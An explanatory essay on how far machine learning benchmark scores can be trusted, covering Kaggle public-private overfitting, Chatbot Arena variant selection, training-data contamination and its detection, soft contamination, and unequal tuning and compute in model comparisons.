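Kaggle usually divides a contest's test items at random into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). Since both parts come from the same population, public scores that are consistently higher than private ones suggest overfitting to the public part.

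They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. The most popular had 35,247 submissions, and its public and private scores matched closely. Overfitting should be worst among the top submissions, so they also checked the top tenth in each of the four largest contests. The public scores were too high in one of the four, by about a point. A stricter statistical test often found larger gaps among the top submissions than chance alone would produce, so there may have been mild overfitting.

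Five contests had much larger gaps, but each had an obvious flaw. In one, the organisers did not divide the items at random. Another had about 4,000 test items, but they were brain recordings from only seven people. The other three had a public or private part of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

Their study covers many more kinds of data and model than the image replications, and it avoids the problem of a changed population. But Kaggle limits how often contestants can submit and picks winners by private score, so contestants have good reason not to optimize for the public score. The results are therefore reassuring about ordinary reuse by people who want their models to work on new data, but less informative about people who benefit from the public score itself.

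### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that competing models make similar mistakes, as Mania and colleagues argued in 2019. Suppose two classifiers each get 20% of 10,000 images wrong. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on about 3,200 images, and the difference between their scores would typically shift by nearly 0.6 points by chance. If they share most of their errors and differ on only 400 images, the typical shift is about 0.2 points. Choosing the higher-scoring of two similar models therefore inflates the reported score less. Recht and colleagues found that convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10. But Kaggle's contestants overfit equally little with a wider range of models, although Roelofs and colleagues suspect that many of them relied on the same software libraries.

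Having many classes also makes a test set harder to exploit. A random list of yes-or-no answers to 10,000 questions will get 5,000 right, give or take 50. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a random list will get about 10 right, give or take 3, so the coin-toss attack has much less variation to exploit. But this can't be the main reason overfitting is rare, because forty of the Kaggle contests used AUC, a measure designed for problems with two classes, and they seemed to overfit about as rarely as the rest, though Roelofs and colleagues had less detailed data for them.

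Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers' habits may protect test sets. If researchers use a test set only to check whether a new model beats the previous best by a clear margin, they are in effect following the Ladder. This is plausible but hard to check, because researchers rarely publish their failed attempts.

Recht and colleagues add that researchers test only a narrow range of models. A real classifier has to do well on the training images before anyone tests it, whereas the coin-toss attack ignores the images altogether. Researchers therefore use the test set only to choose among models that are already good. This explanation fits both the image benchmarks and the Kaggle contests, but Recht and colleagues say their experiments give little reason to prefer it to the Ladder explanation.

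### Rankings and scores

Hardt concludes that rankings replicate even though scores don't, and calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". If that is right, sharing one fixed test set has a benefit that the textbook rule leaves out. If two laboratories each collected their own ImageNet test set from the same published instructions, small differences in how they chose images could shift accuracy by more than ten points, which would hide almost any difference between their models. They could compare the models reliably only by testing both on the same images.

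A later experiment tested how far rankings carry over to a different dataset. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a page by Hardt's department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size and number of classes but is otherwise as different as its makers could manage. They chose images from a noisy web crawl only by how well the captions matched each class, with no human checking. They trained the main ImageNet-era architectures on it from scratch. *ImageNot* (2024) reports that the architectures ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and that each improved on its predecessors by about the same relative amount. The paper warns against assuming that the scores themselves also carry over.

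Rankings are less useful when the new task is more specialised. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer* (2023) examined six real-world datasets for tasks such as detecting melanoma and identifying animals in camera-trap photographs. On four of them, architectures newer than VGG, a network from 2014, brought little or no improvement. The fitted slope was below 0.05, so a model ten points better on ImageNet would be less than half a point better on the real task.

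In the 1990s, support vector machines, a rival method, did about as well as neural networks on handwritten digits, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason that researchers lost interest in neural networks. The comparison was sound for digits, but neural networks proved far better on ImageNet.

### Rankings that combine many tasks

ImageNet ranks models on one task. Benchmarks for language models often combine dozens, and the method of combining them can make the order depend on which other models are in the list. Suppose a benchmark ranks models by their average place across three tasks:

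| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 83% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| D | 45% | 45% | 65% |

With only A and B in the list, A comes first on two tasks and second on the third, so it leads with an average place of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If we add C and D, which are both weak overall, A drops to fourth on the third task and its average becomes 2. B's average stays at 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

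Averaging the accuracies would avoid this problem, since a model's average depends only on its own results. But a plain average gives the most influence to tasks on which scores vary widely, and it makes little sense when tasks use different units. Hardt compares ranking models across several tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine preferences, offers no perfect voting rule, and Hardt reports a similar trade-off for benchmarks: the more diverse the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to irrelevant changes. In his essay, Hardt doesn't report how often adding weak models reorders the leaders in practice, or how many places the leaders move.

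### Testing many variants and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, uses new test items each time. *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025) describes how users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. New prompts rule out memorised answers, but developers can still benefit from luck if they enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result.

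*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies had done this kind of private testing. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, promised improvements in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* but defended the practice. It said that any company may submit as many public and private variants as it likes, as long as the site has capacity, and that larger laboratories naturally submit more.

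The response also includes figures from which we can estimate the effect of luck. The same model, submitted twice, received ratings of 1069 and 1054, with margins of about 27 and 20 points. Arena points out that these ranges overlap, so the difference is consistent with noise. But this noise is what makes it worthwhile to pick the best of several variants. If a margin of 20 points is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 10 points. For a company that submits N equally good variants, the best rating will on average exceed the true one by the following amounts:

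| Variants tested | Average excess in the best rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

In a chess-style rating, a 20-point lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. That difference is small, but it is enough to overtake a slightly better model whose maker submitted only one variant. Applying the same rule to everyone doesn't prevent this, because the gain depends on how many variants each company actually submits. For comparison, picking the best of 27 equally good classifiers on 10,000 images would add at most about 0.8 percentage points to an accuracy of 80%, and less if they made similar errors.

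The calculation probably overstates the luck in Meta's case. Its 27 variants were presumably not equally good, so the one with the highest rating may have been better than the others. The operators also say, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that their rankings reflect "millions of fresh, real human preferences". The published rating keeps some of the luck only if it includes votes cast before Meta chose its variant. Researchers avoid the same problem by choosing a model on a validation set and then scoring it on a separate test set.

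*The Leaderboard Illusion* also describes a second problem. Companies whose models appear more often on the site collect more data about what its users ask and prefer. In the paper's experiments, adding even a limited amount of this data to training raised performance on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same source, by up to 112% in relative terms. New votes wouldn't correct the rating of a model tuned this way, because it really would be better at pleasing Arena's users, whether or not it was better at anything else.

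## Test questions in the training data

A digit classifier could train on MNIST's test images only if someone loaded the wrong file, but a language model can train on test questions without such a mistake, because its developers collect text from the web and most benchmarks are on the web. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual routes. A web crawl can pick up a benchmark's own files, or blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss its questions. Developers can add benchmark-like questions when they later train the model to follow instructions, and some may include test items on purpose to raise a score. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that people also quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forums and derived datasets, so deleting the original file from the training data doesn't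 remove the copies.

For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI's researchers tried to remove overlaps between the training data and the benchmarks, but a bug left some in. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they rescored the finished model on the questions for which they had found no overlap.

Developers also train each new model on a more recent web crawl, which includes any benchmarks published since the last one. Contamination, once an occasional mistake, is now a constant problem, so evaluators have to ask how much of it there is and how it affects scores.

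### Filters and canary strings

The GPT-3 team looked for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that a test question shared with the training data, with n up to 13. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods developers have disclosed since then, most of which are similar. DeepSeek used 10-grams for its R1 model and Anthropic used 20-grams for Claude Opus 4.5, while OpenAI checked GPT-4's data for shared strings of 50 characters. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning but doesn't explain how it works.

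These filters compare wording, so they can flag clean questions and miss contaminated ones. GPT-3's filter flagged over 90% of the items in some reading tests because the passages were on the web, but the overlaps the team inspected did not include the questions or answers. Filters also miss questions that have been translated or reworded. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded test items raised a fairly small model's scores to GPT-4's level, and n-gram filters did not catch the reworded items.

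A canary string is a long random code that the makers of a benchmark put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and drop every document that contains it. This protects the benchmark only if developers run the search, and it misses a question that someone has copied into a forum post without the code. An outsider can also give a model the first few characters of the code. If the model completes it, the model has almost certainly trained on a document that included the code, though that document may not have contained any test questions. BIG-bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, has a canary string, but OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data, and left the benchmark out of its results.

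### Tests on a finished model

Outsiders who can't search the training data can look for traces of it in the model. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the text it trains on. A membership test checks whether a model gives a test question a suspiciously high probability. Deciding what counts as suspicious is hard, because a model may give a simple question like "How many legs does a spider have?" a high probability without having trained on it. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that such signals may become much less informative at the scale of pretraining. One likely reason is that a model trained on trillions of words meets most documents only a few times, so each document has little effect on the probabilities.

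An ordering test needs no threshold. The order of the questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never trained on the file should not tend to assign that order a higher probability than others. An evaluator joins the questions into one long text, computes the probability the model assigns to it in the published order, and repeats this for 99 random orders. If the model has not seen the file, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being the most probable. The test therefore has a known rate of false alarms, which membership tests lack. But it requires access to the model's probabilities, detects only exposure to many questions in their published order, and doesn't estimate how much the exposure raised the score.

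A recall probe looks for direct evidence by getting the model to write out test questions. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tried this on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question. A base model tends to carry on in the same format after answering, so they let it continue and compared the extra questions it wrote with the rest of the test set. They counted a match only if the question, its options and the right answer all agreed word for word.

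Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, including the reference solutions. In one case it reproduced the misspelling "examble". It also wrote out 85% of OpenBookQA, a science quiz, and 80% of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out 9% of HumanEval, none of OpenBookQA and under 1% of GSM8K. ERNIE often produced the questions in the same order as the test file, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on something like that file.

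Even a word-for-word match does not prove that a model was trained on a question. The benchmark WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can often write the other. All four models "recovered" about 13% or 14% of WinoGrande, including two that recovered little else. A lack of matches is even weaker evidence, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. A model trained on the questions one at a time, or on reworded versions, may never write them out in this way.

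Qin and colleagues also recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every recalled item wrong. ERNIE fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, and from first place to last, while DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. This adjustment is severe, because it cut ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100% to 3.7%, the share of problems it hadn't recalled. ERNIE might have solved many of the others without relying on memory, so the new ranking doesn't establish that it is the weakest of the four. The original ranking is no better as evidence, because nobody can tell which of ERNIE's answers came from memory.

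### Freshly written and rewritten questions

If a model has memorised a benchmark, it should do worse on new questions of the same kind. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to GSM8K, on which the top models already scored over 95%. The researchers modelled the study on Recht and colleagues' replication of ImageNet. They created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote without help from language models, and matched it to GSM8K by the number of steps and the size of the answers.

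The new problems were carefully matched to the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Nearly every size and version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the frontier models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. On ImageNet, every model's score had dropped by about the same amount, which suggested that the new images were harder. On GSM1k, the drop depended on the model family, so harder problems can't explain it. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text also tended to have larger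 drops, though the correlation was moderate (squared rank correlation of 0.36).

Frontier developers may have filtered their data better, or their models may have been able to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. A model that can solve nearly every problem also has little to gain from remembering the answers. Even models with large drops could solve many new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved over half of them.

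A later study suggests that frontier models do lose points on fresh variants when the problems are hard enough. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each benchmark problem into a template and write two programs, one to pick new values and one to calculate the answer. For example, "Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob" becomes a problem about n apples and k gifts. They tested 16 models on the original problems and on fresh variants. AIME is an American school mathematics contest whose problems circulate widely, and Beyond-AIME is a less well-known benchmark that is at least as hard.

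| Benchmark | Original problems | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on variants | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 94.85% | 95.20% | +0.35 |
| Beyond-AIME | 100 | 58.34% | 57.30% | −1.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 79.21% | 72.13% | −7.08 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 84.46% | 70.25% | −14.21 |

Every model did worse on the variants of both AIME contests, and scores fell more on the problems that had been public longer. The ranking also changed, with GLM-4.6 falling from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on AIME 2024.

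Familiarity with the original problems would produce this pattern, but there are only 30 problems a year, so a 14-point drop is about four problems. The reported margin of error, about 3 points either way, covers variation among the models but not the chance that new numbers made a few problems harder. That could easily happen, because contest writers choose numbers that make a solution work out neatly. Experts confirmed the answers and checked that each variant kept the original computation, but these checks don't establish that people would find both versions equally hard. The best evidence against added difficulty as the explanation is that scores barely dropped on Beyond-AIME, which went through the same process. Cheng and colleagues accept that only the training data could confirm contamination.

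Rewriting questions is cheap. Converting all of GSM8K cost about $100, and AIME problems cost about $11 each. But it works only if a program can calculate the answer, which rules out most questions about history or law.

Renewed benchmarks replace their questions on a schedule. LiveBench, which began in 2024 with a plan for monthly updates, draws on recent contests, papers and news. LiveCodeBench collects programming contest problems and records the date of each, so evaluators can use only problems published after a model's training data ends. They can also compare scores before and after that date. A sudden fall suggests that the model had seen the older problems, unless the newer ones are harder. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) classes renewal as prevention rather than detection and notes that it needs continuous maintenance. Renewal also loses some of the benefit of a shared test set, because scores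 from March and June come from different questions and a fair comparison requires running the older models again.

### Different words, same solution

A model may have trained on a problem with the same solution as a newly written test question, and checking the question's wording or date will not detect this. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, and they call training on such examples soft contamination.

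They searched for these duplicates in Olmo 3's published training data, using a 1% sample of the pretraining data and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes of text. They converted every text into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They then took the texts closest to each test item and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. A second model rechecked the pairs the first had flagged.

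The researchers found duplicates for 76% of the test problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They then ran the developers' published filters on these pairs. GPT-3's rule removed 6.1% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.1% of the MBPP pairs, while Claude Opus 4.5's removed 0.8% and 0.04%. No single method removed more than 6.5% of either set, and all the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs.

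The MBPP result is less alarming than it sounds. One exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function in another programming language. Any large collection of code will contain such a function. In 43% of the MBPP pairs and 63% of the CodeForces pairs that the researchers classified, the two problems shared only an algorithm.

The CodeForces figure is also sensitive to mistakes by the judge, which examined at least 100 texts for each problem. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of 100 texts per problem, and its mistakes were independent, about 63% of the problems would get at least one false duplicate (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The researchers checked 190 pairs by hand, too few to rule out a 1% error rate, so the figure depends heavily on the second model's recheck. They describe their figures as lower bounds because the judge also missed real duplicates and they searched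 little of the pretraining data. The number of false duplicates and the number of missed ones are both unknown.

The search also found that one of Olmo 3's later training sets contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers had reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, giving the finished model a little more training. One of their benchmarks was the set of 250 murder mysteries in MuSR. A program generates each mystery from a diagram of clues, and the model has to choose between two suspects. They trained the model on versions of 125 mysteries, with reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on all 250. Some versions were exact copies, and others were new stories built on the same clues. They did the same with MBPP, and tested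 each fine-tuned model on a related benchmark as a control.

| Benchmark and training material | Practised half | Other half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: no fine-tuning | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR: exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR: same clues, new story | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MBPP: no fine-tuning | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
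| MBPP: reworded, with new code | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy on the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, did not change. Training on the ordinary texts whose embeddings were closest to MuSR's made little difference, so a similar topic was not enough to produce the gain. On ZebraLogic, however, reworded puzzles barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by over 8 points.

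Duplicates would make up a much smaller share of real training data. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then added four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries to a training set of 10,000 examples, replacing 500 of the originals. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of this gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse in the second half of training. The duplication rate also came from MBPP, and the search had found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data. The experiment therefore estimates how duplicates at that rate would affect MuSR scores, and isn't evidence that they have inflated them.

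### Memorising, practising and learning

The model trained on exact copies of 125 mysteries improved just as much on the 125 it had not trained on. Memorizing answers would not have helped with those, so it must have learned something about how to solve them. What it learned didn't help on TrueDetective and may have been specific to how MuSR's program builds a mystery. But the evidence for this is weak, because the model scored only 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would score about 24%, and a test that hard could miss a real improvement.

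On MBPP, exact copies helped mainly with the copied exercises, which looks like memorising. Reworded exercises helped with both halves of MBPP and also raised accuracy on HumanEval, the control, by nearly 12 points, which suggests the model was learning to program. A filter must label each training text clean or contaminated, but the effects of these texts ranged from recalling one answer to learning a skill that carried over to another benchmark.

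The same program generated both halves of MuSR, so the fine-tuned model's 87% on the held-out half is a fair estimate of how it would do on more mysteries from that program, but the score is misleading as a measure of reasoning in general.

One objection is that practising on test-like questions is a legitimate way to learn, as it is for students who prepare for examinations with past papers. A model that has learned to sort lists from thousands of exercises is still useful to a programmer who needs a list sorted. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, which they call fundamental, that developers may simply aim to cover every common task in training, and that models that work this way are evidently useful. They reply that developers should then state openly that training and test are no longer separate, and that a model that performs well on familiar kinds of problem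 may not be able to handle unfamiliar ones.

I would be wrong to treat either position as correct for every use of a score.

When a model will be used for jobs that resemble the benchmark, practice on similar problems is ordinary learning, and removing those problems from the training data would only make the model worse. But the same practice makes the score too high as a measure of how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. It also distorts comparisons with models that haven't had the practice, which is the problem of training on the test task. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. If only the main score rises, the model has probably learned something specific to that benchmark.

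### Whole tasks and hidden requirements

An agent's task has more parts that can leak than an exam question does. It includes instructions, files, a reference solution and usually hidden tests that decide whether the result is acceptable. Qin and colleagues looked for traces of hidden tests in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, using Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. One task is to write a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, and its instructions set no limits on the voices. When the researchers prompted the model to list those instructions, it gave the exact range of notes that the hidden tests allow for each voice.

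A model could learn the usual vocal ranges from a harmony textbook, so a single match might be a good guess. The overall counts are harder to dismiss. While solving tasks, K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden requirements in 9 of 63, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, did so in 1. When prompted to list their instructions, K3.1 Pro did so in 34 of 66 tasks and Kimi K3 in 6. A language model made these counts and may have misjudged some cases. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier report, which Qin and colleagues set out to replicate. In that report, Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule, and K3.1 kept following the hidden rule.

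Developers who want to keep benchmark tasks out of an agent's training have to compare whole tasks, because different tasks can share commands and file formats, and the same task can appear with different names. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. For benchmarks in which a simulated user reveals requirements gradually, they used the full scenario behind the conversation. They found no run of 13 words shared by a training task and a test item. They then selected the 190 most similar pairs by several measures and had a language model compare the goals, starting conditions, data and constraints of each pair. The model classed none as contaminated.

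This check is more thorough than an n-gram filter, but it covers only the tasks that Zou and colleagues added. They started from Qwen3.5-27B, which had already been trained, and their comparison can't detect benchmark tasks in that earlier training data. They also left reference answers and private scoring criteria out of the comparison, so it wouldn't detect leaks like the one in the harmony task.

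Agents can also find answers during the test, by searching the web or reading a software project's history. Angulo and colleagues point out that contamination can therefore vary from run to run. A benchmark's makers can't certify in advance that a score will be free of it, so evaluators have to isolate the agent and read the record of what it did.

### What a developer can know and report

The principle behind all these controls is that an evaluator should know what the system has seen. Filters and secrecy meet this standard only partly. A private test set prevents exposure to the questions, but Angulo and colleagues describe other ways for the answers to get into the training data. A private genetics test may draw on published case reports that are already there. A question that asks a model to predict a disease's cause from early evidence tests memory instead if the training data include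 the later discovery. New questions can also follow a template that the model has practised many times.

*EvalSafetyGap* finds that no single method covers every type of contamination, so a developer can at best combine several and report what each one checked. Angulo and colleagues propose publishing a short form with every score. "Unknown" is a valid answer on the form, and it will often be the only truthful one an outsider can give about a model with secret training data. Angulo and colleagues also had two outside coders examine 41 reports and papers, none of which addressed all five types of contamination the researchers distinguish. The coders often disagreed about when a question on the form applied, so the form needs clearer rules.

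Spiesberger and colleagues could find the duplicates and the copied logic puzzles only because Olmo 3's developers had published their training data. The researchers warn readers not to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated. Developers who publish their data face scrutiny that a company can avoid by keeping its data secret, even if the secret data contain more test questions.

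## Comparing systems under equal conditions

A difference in score shows that one system is better than another only if testers evaluated both under the same conditions. If one model had five attempts at each problem and another had one, the first model's lead may come from the extra attempts. Shared test sets gave every system the same questions, but researchers still chose how long to tune each system, how to prepare it for the test and how much computing to spend on each answer.

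### Old methods with new tuning

Someone who invents a method usually spends months adjusting it, then compares it with an older method that has been adjusted much less. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, checked whether this had distorted results in language modelling. They compared the LSTM, a network design from 1997, with two newer designs: the recurrent highway network and the NAS cell, which an automated search had produced. All three predict the next word of a text and are usually measured by perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 60 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 60 equally likely words, so lower is better.

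Melis and colleagues gave each design the same number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and had the same automatic tuner choose settings such as the learning rate. These are the results on Penn Treebank, a small collection of text:

| Design | Published perplexity | After equal tuning, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million parameters) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
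| NAS cell | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last place to first. It improved by over 10 points, while the highway network improved by only 3, probably because its inventors had already tuned it well. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently found that a well-tuned plain LSTM could beat more complex designs.

The new comparison wasn't perfectly equal either. Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but the NAS cell with only one. With one layer each, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the NAS cell 59.7, a gap well below the 1.0 that the researchers treat as a reliable difference. So on Penn Treebank, the study shows that the newer designs' published lead came from tuning, but it doesn't show that the LSTM is better than the NAS cell.

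Metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, had the same problem. Papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that in one widely cited paper, the new method used the ResNet50 network while its competitors used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 scored 48.7% on a standard set of bird photographs and GoogleNet scored 41.1%. Most papers also tuned their methods on the test set. When Musgrave and colleagues gave every method the same network and image processing, and tuned each by cross-validation, most performed about equally well.

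An ablation can show where a gain came from. The researcher removes one component, retrains the system and measures how much worse it does. Melis and colleagues' models used the same word representations for input and output. Without this sharing, the 24-million-parameter LSTM's perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2, worse than the highway network's 62.2 with sharing. A researcher who shared the representations only in the highway network could therefore have reversed the ranking.

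Lipton and Steinhardt, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that authors often propose many changes at once without proper ablations, even though a single change may be responsible for the whole gain. They caution that an ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. For example, if two components do the same job, removing either one makes little difference, so both look useless even though the system may fail if both are removed.

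### Training on the test task

Language models can also differ in how they were prepared for the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured the effect of this preparation on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using MMLU's multiple-choice questions and GSM8K's arithmetic problems.

They first split the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers began to report practices that bring training closer to the tests. Some added instructions and worked answers to the pretraining data, and others chose their mix of data by its effect on benchmark scores. These practices don't require any test questions, though they may overlap with soft contamination.

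The newer models might also have scored higher simply because they used more computing power. The researchers estimated each model's pretraining compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens thus used about 8.4 × 10²² arithmetic operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α·max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

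- A is the model's accuracy and C its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU because each question has four options.
- c_e is the point, on the logarithmic scale, at which accuracy starts to rise with compute. Below it, the max term is zero.
- α is how much accuracy rises with each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
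- θ is the newer models' average lead. If two models used the same compute, every other term is equal, so θ is the expected difference between them.

The newer models led by 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave all 56 models the same further training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more, in some cases from chance to well above it. As a result, both gaps fell to 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

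That suggests the newer models had led because of their preparation, but newer and older models differ in many ways, so the researchers ran a control experiment using only older models. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger ones on the task data and compared the copies with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups then received the full further training, the gaps fell to 0.6 points. Task training is therefore enough to produce a lead of this size, and giving both groups the full further training can remove a lead that task training caused.

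Another experiment changed the form of the questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the evaluator checks which answer the model considers the most probable continuation of the question. The model never sees a list of options. In this format, newer and older models differed by about a point or less. The researchers then rewrote both tests in MMLU's format, with all the options listed and the model choosing one:

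| Comparison | Gap before further training (points) | Gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuned and original older models, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuned and original older models, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

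The questions had not changed, so the newer models suddenly led because they were better at choosing from a list, not because they knew more science. The reverse change, putting MMLU in the cloze format, cut their lead to 0.8 points. Memorised test questions are therefore unlikely to explain most of the MMLU gap.

Results on GSM8K are harder to interpret, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as a format. The newer models were better at school arithmetic as released, and the equal scores afterwards show only that the older models could catch up when given the same training.

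The correction also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Meta's Llama 2 at equal compute, and the Pythia models scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families improved with compute at about the same rate, and none was clearly ahead. But the ranking depends on what the comparison holds equal. Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B used similar pretraining compute and scored about the same, but Llama 3 8B is nearly nine times smaller and much cheaper to run, so it would look far better in a comparison at equal size.

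Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their remedy to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, and afterwards the organisers let everyone train that way rather than banning it. An evaluator can give every language model the same preparation only with access to the models' weights (their parameters) and enough suitable training data. To compare models at equal compute, the evaluator also needs to know how many tokens each was trained on. Companies keep the weights and token counts of closed models such as GPT and Claude secret, so outsiders can compare them as finished products but can't tell how much of a lead comes from preparation.

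### Attempts, effort and cost

A developer can also raise a score after training by using more computation on each problem. DeepMind's AlphaCode solved almost no programming-contest problems when it generated one answer per problem, over 15% with 1,000 answers and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if any of the up to ten answers AlphaCode selected was right. Comparing two such systems means little unless both generate the same number of answers or cost the same to run.

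*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) found that developers of coding agents had neglected this condition. The leading agents on HumanEval ran their code on the example tests in each of its 164 problems and used elaborate methods to repair code that failed. The paper compared these agents with a simple baseline called warming, which asks GPT-4 for a solution, runs the same example tests and, if the code fails, asks again with slightly more randomness each time, up to a fixed limit. Warming solved 93.2% of the problems for $2.45. LDB, the most accurate of the elaborate agents, solved 93.3% for $6.36, while LATS, another of them, solved 88.0% for $134.50.

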